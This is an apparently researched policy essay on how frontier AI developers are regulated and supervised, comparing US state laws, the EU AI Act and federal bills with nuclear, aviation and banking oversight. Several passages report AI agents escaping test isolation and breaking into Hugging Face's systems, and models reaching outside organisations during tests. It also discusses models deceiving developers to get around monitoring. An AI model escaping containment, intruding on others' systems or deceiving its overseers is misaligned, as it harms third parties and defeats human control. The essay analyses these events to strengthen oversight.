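A code of practice published in July 2025 fills part of the gap. Companies that choose to sign it can use it to demonstrate that they comply, while others must demonstrate it another way. Under its safety chapter, a company writes a framework, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and commits not to proceed with a model that fails them. This resembles SB 53, except that the company also has a statutory duty to mitigate risk. The European Commission can ask whether the criteria were good enough, as well as whether the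 company followed them.

The EU does not license these models either. A developer must notify the Commission that its model has crossed the threshold, but can release it without waiting for approval. The Commission can later require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

### What a breach can cost

The largest penalties differ enormously between the states and the EU.

| Law | Main duty applies from | Deadline for reporting a critical incident | Maximum penalty |
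|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

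For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty for one violation is 0.005% of revenue, or $1 million. The European maximum is 3%, or $600 million. An earlier version of SB 53 would have allowed $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but legislators cut the figure to address opponents' concerns.

Suppose a developer would lose $20 million by delaying a release to keep a promise in its framework. A $1 million penalty would leave the developer $19 million better off for breaking the promise, even if the Attorney General were certain to discover and prove the breach. Multiple violations would raise the penalty, but the Acts do not specify how to count them. Bad publicity and lost customers may deter a developer more than the fine does.

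Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties. In all three states, the penalty clause covers only large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The Commission can impose its larger fines only if it shows that the developer committed the breach intentionally or negligently. European officials may therefore still have to argue about reasonable care.

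### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents, programs that use a model to do tasks on their own. During the test, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack. In August, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported that the agents were supposed to be isolated but that about 700 of roughly 1,200 had joined in. Whether or not OpenAI met its legal duties, the case is useful for comparing what an authority would have to prove under each kind of duty.

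Suppose the law had set a fixed limit barring any system being tested from entering an outside computer without the owner's permission. The authority would need to prove that OpenAI's system entered Hugging Face's systems without Hugging Face's permission. OpenAI's precautions would be irrelevant. A better limit might prohibit any working connection between a hacking test and the public internet, because an inspector could check for one before anything went wrong. But some useful tests may need a connection, so the law would have to allow exceptions, and someone would have to decide which tests qualify.

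Under a duty of reasonable care, the authority would have to establish not only the break-in but also what OpenAI knew about its agents' abilities, what further isolation was available, what it would have cost and whether it would have stopped them. OpenAI would hold most of that evidence. If other developers isolated their tests no better, OpenAI could cite common practice, as the tug owner did in *The T. J. Hooper*, and the court could reject that defence, as Judge Hand did. The authority would have a strong argument that the break-in was foreseeable, since a company that tests a system for hacking already suspects that it can hack. OpenAI could answer that it ran the test because it did not yet know how well the system could hack.

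Because SB 1047's duty concerned critical harm, California would also have had to show that weak isolation created a risk of mass casualties, $500 million of damage or something comparably severe. Hugging Face could sue over much smaller losses under ordinary negligence law. SB 53 leaves that right intact, because its duties add to those under other laws.

Of the three state laws, only SB 53 had a framework duty in effect in July 2026. To enforce it, California's Attorney General would start with what OpenAI had promised. The framework must cover catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight, but the Act does not require any particular isolation. If a company had promised to disconnect every hacking test from the internet, the Attorney General would only need to prove that a test was connected. But if it had promised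 isolation "appropriate to the risk", the Attorney General would have to prove what was appropriate, which would raise the same questions as a duty of reasonable care.

It is also uncertain whether SB 53 requires a developer to report such an event as a "critical safety incident". Loss of control of a model and theft of model weights qualify only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also qualifies, but the law defines that risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

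The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". A hacking test is not obviously designed to elicit deception of the developer, so the exclusion might not apply. But the Attorney General would still have to prove both the deception and the higher risk. A developer might not have to report a model's break-in at another company that cost the victim $100 million, if nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive the developer.

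### Whether anyone could write a fixed limit yet

Defenders of the current laws can reply that nobody can measure a model's danger well enough to set a limit. Brookings acknowledges that uncovering everything a frontier model can do is difficult and that the methods are still developing. The sponsors of SB 1047 met the same problem when they dropped a requirement that developers specify their tests before training. Calvin explained that testing can be iterative, so a developer might not know in advance which tests it will need.

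This is a good argument against a limit on outcomes, such as a maximum 1 in 10,000 chance that a model will help someone make a weapon. No current test could show that a model met such a limit. A poorly supported number can also give false comfort, as the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds did on the 737 MAX.

Poor measurement also undermines the companies' own frameworks. SB 53 requires developers to define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If tests cannot show whether a model has crossed a legal threshold, they cannot show whether it has crossed a company's threshold either. A company's real advantage is that it can correct a bad threshold in weeks, while a legislature may take years. The states have done little to close that gap. California's Department of Technology must review every year which models and developers SB 53 should cover, but not how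 safe the models must be. New York's new office may add reporting and publication requirements.

Under the American AI laws, a developer whose tests could not rule out a serious danger can still publish its framework, summarise its tests and release the model, as long as its own framework allows release. A licensing system might make the developer wait for better tests.

The argument from measurement is also weak against fixed limits on a developer's conduct. An inspector doesn't need to know how capable a model is to check whether a hacking test is connected to the internet, whether the company logs what its agents do, or whether someone outside the project can shut a test down. Legislators would still have to decide which of these precautions are worth their cost, and a system that kept trying might get around any of them. But legislators have already set fixed reporting deadlines, of 72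 hours or 15 days, without needing a reliable measure of catastrophic risk.

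## Who checks AI developers

An inspector could easily check whether a hacking test is connected to the internet, but would first need the right to inspect it. No AI statute in the United States yet lets an official examine a frontier model before its release. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand access since 2 August 2026.

| Body | Can it examine a model? | Can it stop a model? |
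|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, by demanding documents and access | Yes, by making the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU |
| State attorneys general | They can investigate a suspected breach | No, the state AI laws let them seek penalties |
| US Commerce Department | No AI statute gives it the right | Not under an AI law, but Washington used export controls to do so in June 2026 |
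| Auditors under Illinois's SB 315 | They will check whether the developer complies | No |

California's SB 53 makes a large developer describe how it uses outside evaluators, but does not make it hire any.

### The European office

Only the AI Office can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Before August it depended on developers' goodwill. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was still under pressure to let EU institutions examine its Mythos model, IAPP reported. A Commission spokesman said the EU would obtain access to Mythos "if needed" once the office's powers began. Under the implementing rules, the Commission could appoint independent experts and require access to source code and model weights, according to the law firm CMS.

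The AI Office prefers to start with persuasion, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. Writing as a representative of developers, Mätzler calls the earlier supervision "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

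The European Commission reportedly sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In the first, the Commission asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It did not publish the recipients' names. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined the informal talks. A company that talks to the Commission may therefore avoid a formal request, which rewards cooperation but moves supervision into meetings that outsiders cannot follow.

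The EU AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic about tests in which its models had gained access to three outside organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

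Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts some research and the models escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If that argument fails, the office could examine a model on sale in Europe but would have little power over the tests in which a developer might lose control of it.

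The office is also small. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain wants 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If all 38 new staff worked on safety, the office would have 78 people, about half that number. The FAA had 45 people overseeing Boeing's certification unit alone, and they did not learn how MCAS worked.

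The office also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise it and a secure channel through which employees of AI developers can report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The employee channel may matter more than the extra inspectors. In Japan, a whistleblower exposed the false earthquake data at Hamaoka after the regulator's review had missed it.

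### Export controls as an off switch

The US government has stopped frontier models once, without any law written for the purpose. Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of restrictions under US export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access resumed the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

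Congress wrote export-control law to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers, not to decide whether a product is safe enough to sell. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provisions on judicial review. A reactor owner can challenge an NRC order in court as arbitrary, but a company subject to export controls generally has to rely on narrower claims, such as a breach of the Constitution.

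The 18 days of restrictions could reflect a real danger that Anthropic fixed, or political pressure that officials later relaxed. The administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The ban is a reason to ask about motive, but it does not prove retaliation. To judge the episode, an outsider would need to know what danger officials saw on 12 June and what had changed by the end of the month. The same kind of evidence was missing at Davis-Besse, where the NRC had been lenient. A severe decision needs a written reason at least as much as a lenient one, since a company can lose its customers as a result.

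In September the government tried a much softer approach. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Associated Press reported. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. But the Accord is voluntary, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking any law. Companies may still comply to avoid angering a government that has shown it can suspend their models, though nobody has defined its discretion to do so.

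### Who chooses and pays the auditors

The Illinois act requires the developer to obtain an annual audit. Unless officials assign the auditors, the developer will ordinarily choose and pay its own, as companies do for their financial accounts. The two most detailed federal proposals keep this arrangement and add some government control.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organisations. A developer would have to hire one if its revenue exceeded $5 billion and it had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If the verifier determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer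 the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Congress's audit agency would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

Fathom, a group that supports the bill, likes that verifiers would compete to improve their methods and could lose their licences for poor work. Competition is useful if developers want the most rigorous check, but they may prefer an easier one, as some American banks seemed to when they chose the Office of Thrift Supervision as their regulator.

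Anthropic has drafted a bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them only if the payment did not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator may still expect to lose the next contract after an unfavourable one. Suppose a developer pays $20 million a year and usually keeps its evaluator for five years. An honest warning could cost the evaluator up to $100 million. If staying silent carries a 10% chance of losing a licence worth $300 million, the expected loss is only $30 million. Evaluators have more reason to stay silent where few developers are large enough to need an evaluator, because each developer provides a large share of an evaluator's income.

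Outside verifiers would still be more independent than the Boeing employees who approved parts of the 737 MAX, since they would not depend on the developer for promotion. Unlike those employees, they also would not make findings on the government's behalf. But a verifier would have to warn Commerce only if it decided that a risk was imminent, so it would have no duty to report a risk it considered serious but uncertain.

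### Two bills and the power to suspend

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Anthropic told Reuters that its own draft, which Politico revealed in October, would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments". The two proposals have much the same structure but differ over who could suspend a model.

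| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can suspend a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Scale of harm | At least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Sources of harm | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, harmful conduct without human oversight, or escape from control | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from control |
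| State laws | Would override frontier AI rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Would override some rules on the same subjects |

Both proposals also require the risk to be imminent. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to state the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, then justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. The developer could also go to court. These rules would have answered most of the questions that the June suspension raises.

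They might not prevent another one, however. The bill makes its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds". An official who cited a different ground, such as keeping a technology from a foreign rival, could argue that the procedure did not apply. Anthropic's draft would close more of that gap, because it bars every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model.

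The draft would also protect Anthropic from the kind of order it received in June. Anthropic has an obvious private interest in that protection, but it is reasonable to ask for it from any government. It is harder to decide whether a model should stay available during a dispute. If the Commerce Secretary can act first, the model stays off while the two sides argue. If the Secretary must first persuade a judge, the model stays on, and the government has to prove an imminent danger with evidence mostly held by the developer. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, so the government will probably have more trouble proving the danger than getting a quick ruling.

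Reuters reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no incident developers have recently disclosed caused $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. The Hugging Face break-in would therefore have justified a suspension only if officials could show that something far worse was about to happen.

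The FRONTIER Act would do better on reporting. The bill counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, and Trahan's summary, unlike SB 53, does not require anyone to have been hurt. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor, wanted to add containment rules after the Hugging Face incident. Penalties for most violations would run to $1 million a day, so once someone proved the breach, a company that saved $20 million by breaking its promises would lose that gain within three weeks.

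Its benchmark for safety is weak, though, because it lets a very useful model carry a risk that the developer could cheaply reduce. Verifiers would ask whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Suppose a model brings $10 billion of benefits and $2 billion of expected catastrophic harm, and a $50 million safeguard would cut that harm to $500 million. The model would pass the American benchmark without the safeguard. Under the British test of what is reasonably practicable, the developer would have to install it, because it would prevent $1.5 billion of expected harm for a thirtieth of that amount.

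### The Senate and a body run by industry

The Republican Senate majority leader, John Thune, worked on a bill about catastrophic risks with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to The News International. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that three other Democratic senators, led by Mark Warner, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act.

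Maria Cantwell's framework comes closest to a licence. It calls for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, to write safety standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm. Independent auditors would then verify that a developer met federal safeguards before it released the model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. A developer whose tests could not rule out a serious danger might therefore have to wait, as a reactor owner does in Japan, though the length of the wait would depend on standards that nobody has yet written.

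In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) accepts that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state laws. He considers a patchwork of rules costly and confusing. That is a fair complaint about conflicting duties, but California, New York and Illinois have adopted very similar ones. Replacing them with equivalent federal duties would save companies little money, and weaker duties would remove real protection.

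Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, checks that they comply and can fine or expel them. Its members' fees pay for most of this work. A similar body for AI could offer salaries that attract engineers, and could revise its rules faster than Congress could change the law. But FINRA has authority over brokers because most cannot deal with the public without belonging to it, and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals. An AI body with compulsory membership would in effect grant licences. If membership were voluntary, a developer could leave when the rules became inconvenient. No American agency yet has the authority to supervise such a body.

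Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. The new version would override only state laws that were less strict, and would add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and sponsors must then reintroduce them.

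### Whether the industry has captured AI policy

AI companies influence policy. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described the industry setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned industry influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. The interviews predate SB 53, and because they record experts' perceptions, they can't show what would have happened without the companies' efforts.

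People also move easily between AI companies and the organisations that study them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with many contributors, advises on how to implement SB 53. By the time it appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another to California's emergency services office, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. The report discloses these moves. They suggest that regulators, critics and companies recruit from the same small group, which is one of the conditions for cultural capture, but they do not show that the report's advice favours anyone.

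The state bills are the best place to apply Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Legislators removed most of SB 1047's fines for carelessness that had not yet caused harm, cut SB 53's maximum penalty by 90%, and dropped the New York bill's ban on releasing certain dangerous models.

A critic could define the public interest as making safety violations unprofitable, then show that a $1 million penalty often fails to do that. All three bills also moved in the direction that many developers wanted. It is harder to show that lobbying caused these changes. SB 1047 is the only bill for which a report links a major change to a particular company, Anthropic, and it never became law. Governors who feared driving AI companies away, or who thought the duties premature, might have made the same decisions without any lobbying. The record shows influence over drafts and raises a serious suspicion about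 the laws, but does not prove it.

The federal evidence is mixed. In June the government suspended a leading developer's models, which a captured government would be unlikely to do. But the Commerce Department, which would supervise AI developers under both bills, faces accusations of favouring the chipmaker Nvidia. Lau and colleagues recount that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and House Democrats are investigating whether financial interests affected its decisions. Congress should consider these accusations before giving the department the power to license verifiers, although they concern chip exports and so are not evidence about model safety.

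Some critics fear the opposite, that large developers want strict rules to keep out competitors, as Stigler thought industries generally did. An audit that costs $10 million takes 1% of a $1 billion AI budget but only 0.1% of a $10 billion one. If they were right, the leading companies would ask for expensive duties that also covered smaller rivals.

The current proposals mostly do not fit that prediction. Anthropic's framework, on which it based its draft, applies only to developers with annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual research spending above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts. The FRONTIER Act imposes its most costly duties only on the largest firms, and lets Commerce raise the thresholds by rule but not lower them. A growing company's costs would jump when it crossed a threshold, which might protect the companies already above it. But a company that mainly wanted to keep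 out newcomers would have asked for a much lower threshold.

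## Ways to make discretion answerable

The NRC left no record of the meeting at which it let Davis-Besse keep running, the FAA did not know how MCAS worked, and Japan's NISA let a plant operate for years while its owner studied the tsunami risk. A remedy for one of these faults may not fix the others, and every remedy requires money, time or expertise.

### Limits, burdens of proof and waivers

Under a reasonable-effort duty, a very dangerous plant can comply if it would be expensive to improve. Suppose the estuary plant has one year left to run and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood that would do £5 billion of damage. The expected loss is £5 million, so even with a multiplier of ten, the firm would not have to spend £80 million on a better wall. If the law also set a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the firm would have to build the wall or close. The top band of HSE's framework works this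 way.

Whoever chooses the limit may choose badly. The Transportation Research Board warns of a "streetlight effect", in which regulators limit what is easy to measure instead of what causes the harm. A strict limit can also take away a firm's choice of method. When the US Environmental Protection Agency cut one emissions limit by nearly 90% in 2007, most engine makers had to fit catalytic converters because no other technology available at the time would meet it.

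Placing the burden of proof on the licensee addresses a different problem, that the licensee holds most of the evidence. Section 40 places the burden on the defendant in British criminal trials. A safety case places it on the firm before any accident, by requiring the firm to show that its plan is adequate. British and Norwegian regulators use safety cases offshore, but they need relatively large staffs to oversee fewer than 500 installations. The American offshore regulator has about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 installations. North Sea safety cases are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the regulator accepted a weak argument. A firm that must prove its case also has a motive to invent the proof, as Chubu's staff did at Hamaoka. The regulator therefore also needs the right to see the data the firm left out.

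Expiry dates on waivers can keep leniency from continuing by default. If the regulator publishes each waiver with its reasons and sets a date for it to lapse, an official has to sign a new decision to extend it. The NRC set no such date for fire watches, and one plant kept its watches for more than five years. The case for expiry dates rests on episodes like this one rather than on a comparison of regulators with and without them.

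Abolishing waivers would go too far because, as the Transportation Research Board points out, a rule requiring a particular technology can allow a better one only through a waiver or an amendment. But requiring waivers to be renewed would take staff time. If the NRC's 900 fire exemptions had each expired after five years, its staff would have had to review an average of 180 a year. At an assumed 100 hours each, that would have occupied about ten people full time.

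### Separate promoters and investigators

A regulator that must also promote an industry has a reason to overlook its dangers. Japan's 2012 reform separated the two roles, and the new regulator later halted its review of Hamaoka even though the government wanted reactors restarted. But separation alone is not enough, since the NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power when it let Davis-Besse keep running. Separation can also deprive officials of useful information, and a regulator that answers only for accidents may give too little weight to the benefits of electricity.

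Accident investigation needs to be separate from regulation, because a regulator that investigates a crash may have to criticise its own approval. In the United States the NTSB investigates accidents but does not write the safety rules, so it was free to find that the FAA had contributed to the door plug failure. The NTSB cannot force a regulator to change a rule, but it can make one explain its decisions. The Transportation Research Board notes that the US pipeline regulator has to justify its choice of rules in response to the NTSB's recommendations.

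The main drawback is that investigators usually have to wait for an accident. Reports of near misses let them study problems earlier. The US offshore safety regulator has asked a separate statistical agency to run a voluntary, confidential system for these reports. Workers may be more willing to admit a mistake to an agency that cannot punish their employer, but confidentiality prevents outsiders from using the reports to judge a particular firm.

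### Inspectors, job moves and outside groups

The NRC permanently posts at least two inspectors at each nuclear plant. These resident inspectors can notice what a company leaves out of its reports, but they may not understand what they see, as happened with the boric acid at Davis-Besse. They therefore need support from specialists. The Union of Concerned Scientists told the NRC that its specialist engineering inspections look for hidden faults and provide insights not readily available from the rest of its basic inspection programme. The group opposed replacing these inspections with plants' self-assessments.

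An inspector who stays too long may start to see the plant as its managers do. Moving inspectors every five years reduces that risk but wastes some of their knowledge. If an inspector needs a year to learn a plant, that takes up a fifth of each posting. If a plant has two inspectors, the regulator can stagger their moves so that one of them always knows the plant.

Limits on job moves are meant to stop officials from being lenient in the hope of a better-paid post, but a short ban leaves most of the reward in place. Suppose an official expects to earn $300,000 a year more in industry for the last ten years of her career, or $3 million in all. A two-year ban still leaves her $2.4 million, if the firm will wait. A longer ban would remove more of the reward but discourage people from joining the regulator. The US pipeline regulator already struggles to hire and keep qualified inspectors, partly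 because industry pays better. The evidence that job moves cause leniency is weak, which favors a milder rule that bars officials from cases involving a firm with which they are discussing a job.

Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving public-interest groups a role in regulation, which they call tripartism. A group would share the regulator's information, join its negotiations, and be able to bring a case if the regulator did not. A firm that had won over the regulator would also have to win over the group. Because the group might be captured too, Ayres and Braithwaite would let rival groups compete for the role.

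There is some evidence that outsiders can help hold regulators to account. A local group called GUARD defeated in court the NRC's claim that a list of hospitals counted as medical arrangements. In the North Sea, regulators consult offshore workers through their unions, and the Transportation Research Board credits this practice with adding some openness.

Participation takes time, and a group that can't afford engineers may achieve little by taking part. The American nuclear industry wants to limit the delay. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025) recommends hearings that let outsiders take part while keeping projects on schedule. That is reasonable if the schedule leaves the group time to read the evidence, because otherwise it can speak at the hearing but will have little to say.

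### When results and plans work

The form of the rule affects how well these remedies work. The Transportation Research Board's committee found that rules based on results suit hazards that an inspector can measure and that have a well-understood link to the final harm. Mercury emissions from power stations meet both conditions, so a limit on them is suitable. Industrial catastrophes are much harder to regulate this way, because many combinations of small failures can cause one.

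Rules that require a firm to write and follow a safety plan can deal with combinations the regulator does not know about. They are most useful where sites differ widely, and they depend on competent firms and inspectors. The committee knew of only one study that could show such rules caused an improvement. Bennear (2007) compared more than 30,000 American manufacturing sites and estimated that compulsory planning had cut toxic emissions by about 30%, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after six years. Emissions are also far easier to count than narrowly avoided disasters. Norway's offshore regulator calculates that the risk of a major accident has halved in a decade, but major accidents are too rare for anyone to confirm this.

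The quality of inspection matters as much as the quality of the plan. The US pipeline regulator gives its own auditors a 132-page manual for reviewing the plans of large gas pipelines. For local gas networks, state inspectors use an 11-page form with about 50 questions, most of which need only a yes or no. One question is whether the operator's procedures contain a method for ranking risks, and an operator with a bad method could truthfully answer yes.

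The committee also warns that if regulators harshly punish firms for missing goals the firms set themselves, firms may set easier goals. AI developers might likewise weaken their frameworks if states raised the penalties for violating them.

### Peer review with a regulator behind it

The American nuclear industry also reviews its own plants. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was formed after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, on the recommendation of a panel President Carter had set up. INPO sets performance objectives and sends teams to check whether plants meet them. Reviewers who have run reactors can spot problems that a generalist would miss. A nuclear consultant quoted in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* called INPO's oversight very comprehensive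 and thought it went "well beyond what the NRC does", although this informed opinion does not measure safety.

Companies have a financial reason to accept this scrutiny. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC's inspectors, argues that plant owners set up INPO once they realised that federal liability law made them insure one another. He also claims that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. Suppose each of 100 reactors had to contribute $100 million after an accident at any of them. One careless owner could cost the others $9.9 billion, so they would want to find that owner before an accident happened. Devanney is an advocate, but this incentive is plausible.

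INPO cannot close a plant, but a company that ignored its peers would still have to deal with the NRC, which can. In 2010, the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Bill Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said the body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported. Peer review also did not prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse, which FirstEnergy found more than 20 years after INPO began work.

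Peer review makes a plant answer to other owners rather than to the people who live near it. It can also draw the regulator and the industry closer together. The NRC prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention* (2026), the country's official account of its nuclear safety, jointly with INPO, so neither body was giving an independent view of the other.

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw lessons from aviation and nuclear power for AI industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. They argue that voluntary bodies can make good use of developers' expertise. But AI developers do not insure one another, and an accident at one company might send its customers to its competitors. Legislators could give developers a reason to police one another by making every large developer contribute to a common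 compensation fund. Without such a fund or a regulator that can act when peer pressure fails, a voluntary body would have much less influence than INPO.

### Which remedies suit AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. These works describe large differences between the two: AI is software, it changes quickly, private companies lead its development, and outsiders have trouble verifying what those companies have done. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it can show which nuclear methods would fail for AI. The differences affect some remedies much more than others.

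| Remedy | How well it suits AI |
|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Well for precautions such as isolating a test, poorly for a model's overall danger |
| Burden of proof on the developer | Well, if someone else can repeat the developer's tests |
| Expiring waivers | Well, but they should last months, not years |
| Separating promotion from regulation | Well, since governments also want their AI companies to succeed |
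| Independent investigation | Well, if it covers near misses |
| Resident inspectors | Fairly well, though access to records matters more than an office on site |
| Limits on job moves | Poorly, because few people have the expertise |
| Public-interest groups | Fairly well, if they can protect dangerous information |

The accident record for AI is too short to show that releasing powerful models is safe. If each release carried a nearly 6% risk of catastrophe, there would still be a 5% chance of 50 releases without one. Fifty safe releases therefore cannot rule out a risk that nobody would accept in an aircraft. Investigators of AI incidents will have to learn mainly from near misses, and Hatz cites a recommendation by Ortega that developers decide beforehand which events they will report. It would be safer for the regulator to write that list, since a developer could leave off events that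 embarrass it.

Weak measurement makes approval before release harder, too. *Certified Safe* proposes that developers get a regulator's permission before training a very large model and satisfy the regulator again before releasing it. The paper acknowledges that the regulator would need a complete list of safety requirements and a reliable experiment for each, and that a company might use an unapproved model internally. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, finds that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. AI companies instead tend to rely on loosely defined warning signs, possibly followed by loosely defined responses.

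*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as a duty to develop AI safely, and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves. Rules written too early may soon be out of date or encourage box-ticking. The advice assumes, among other things, that safety practices are still immature and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.

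The plan also requires regulators and third parties to oversee developers closely from the start. American state laws provide little of that oversight, so developers largely judge themselves. Schuett and colleagues accept that some requirements could already be rules. A requirement to isolate hacking tests is a good candidate.

### Supervision borrowed from banking

Regulators watch large banks much more closely than AI developers. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had teams of 15 to 20 people working on each of the eight largest American banking groups. Such supervisors can demand almost any document, question staff and attend internal meetings. They read regular reports, some daily, and occasionally study one subject in depth.

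Continuous supervision would suit AI because it would cover the months before release, when a developer may already be using its most capable model internally. It would also make the rules harder to game, because companies can't prepare for unexpected questions as they can for a standard report. The small number of leading developers keeps the cost down. A team of 20 at each of six companies would total 120 people and, at $300,000 per person, cost $36 million a year, which the regulator could recover in fees.

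The same closeness increases the risk of capture. Supervisors have wide discretion, meet the same executives for years, and promise confidentiality in return for frank answers. Supervisors who paid close attention to individual banks also missed the danger from links between them before the 2008 financial crisis.

Bank supervisors responded to the crisis by examining the same question at several banks at once. Comparing AI developers in this way would also guard against capture, since a supervisor who had accepted poor isolation at one developer would have to explain why five others did better. In a 2025 paper on supervising AI developers, Peter Wills suggests further safeguards, including reassigning supervisors at least every five years, making them wait before joining a company they supervised, and using overlapping agencies.

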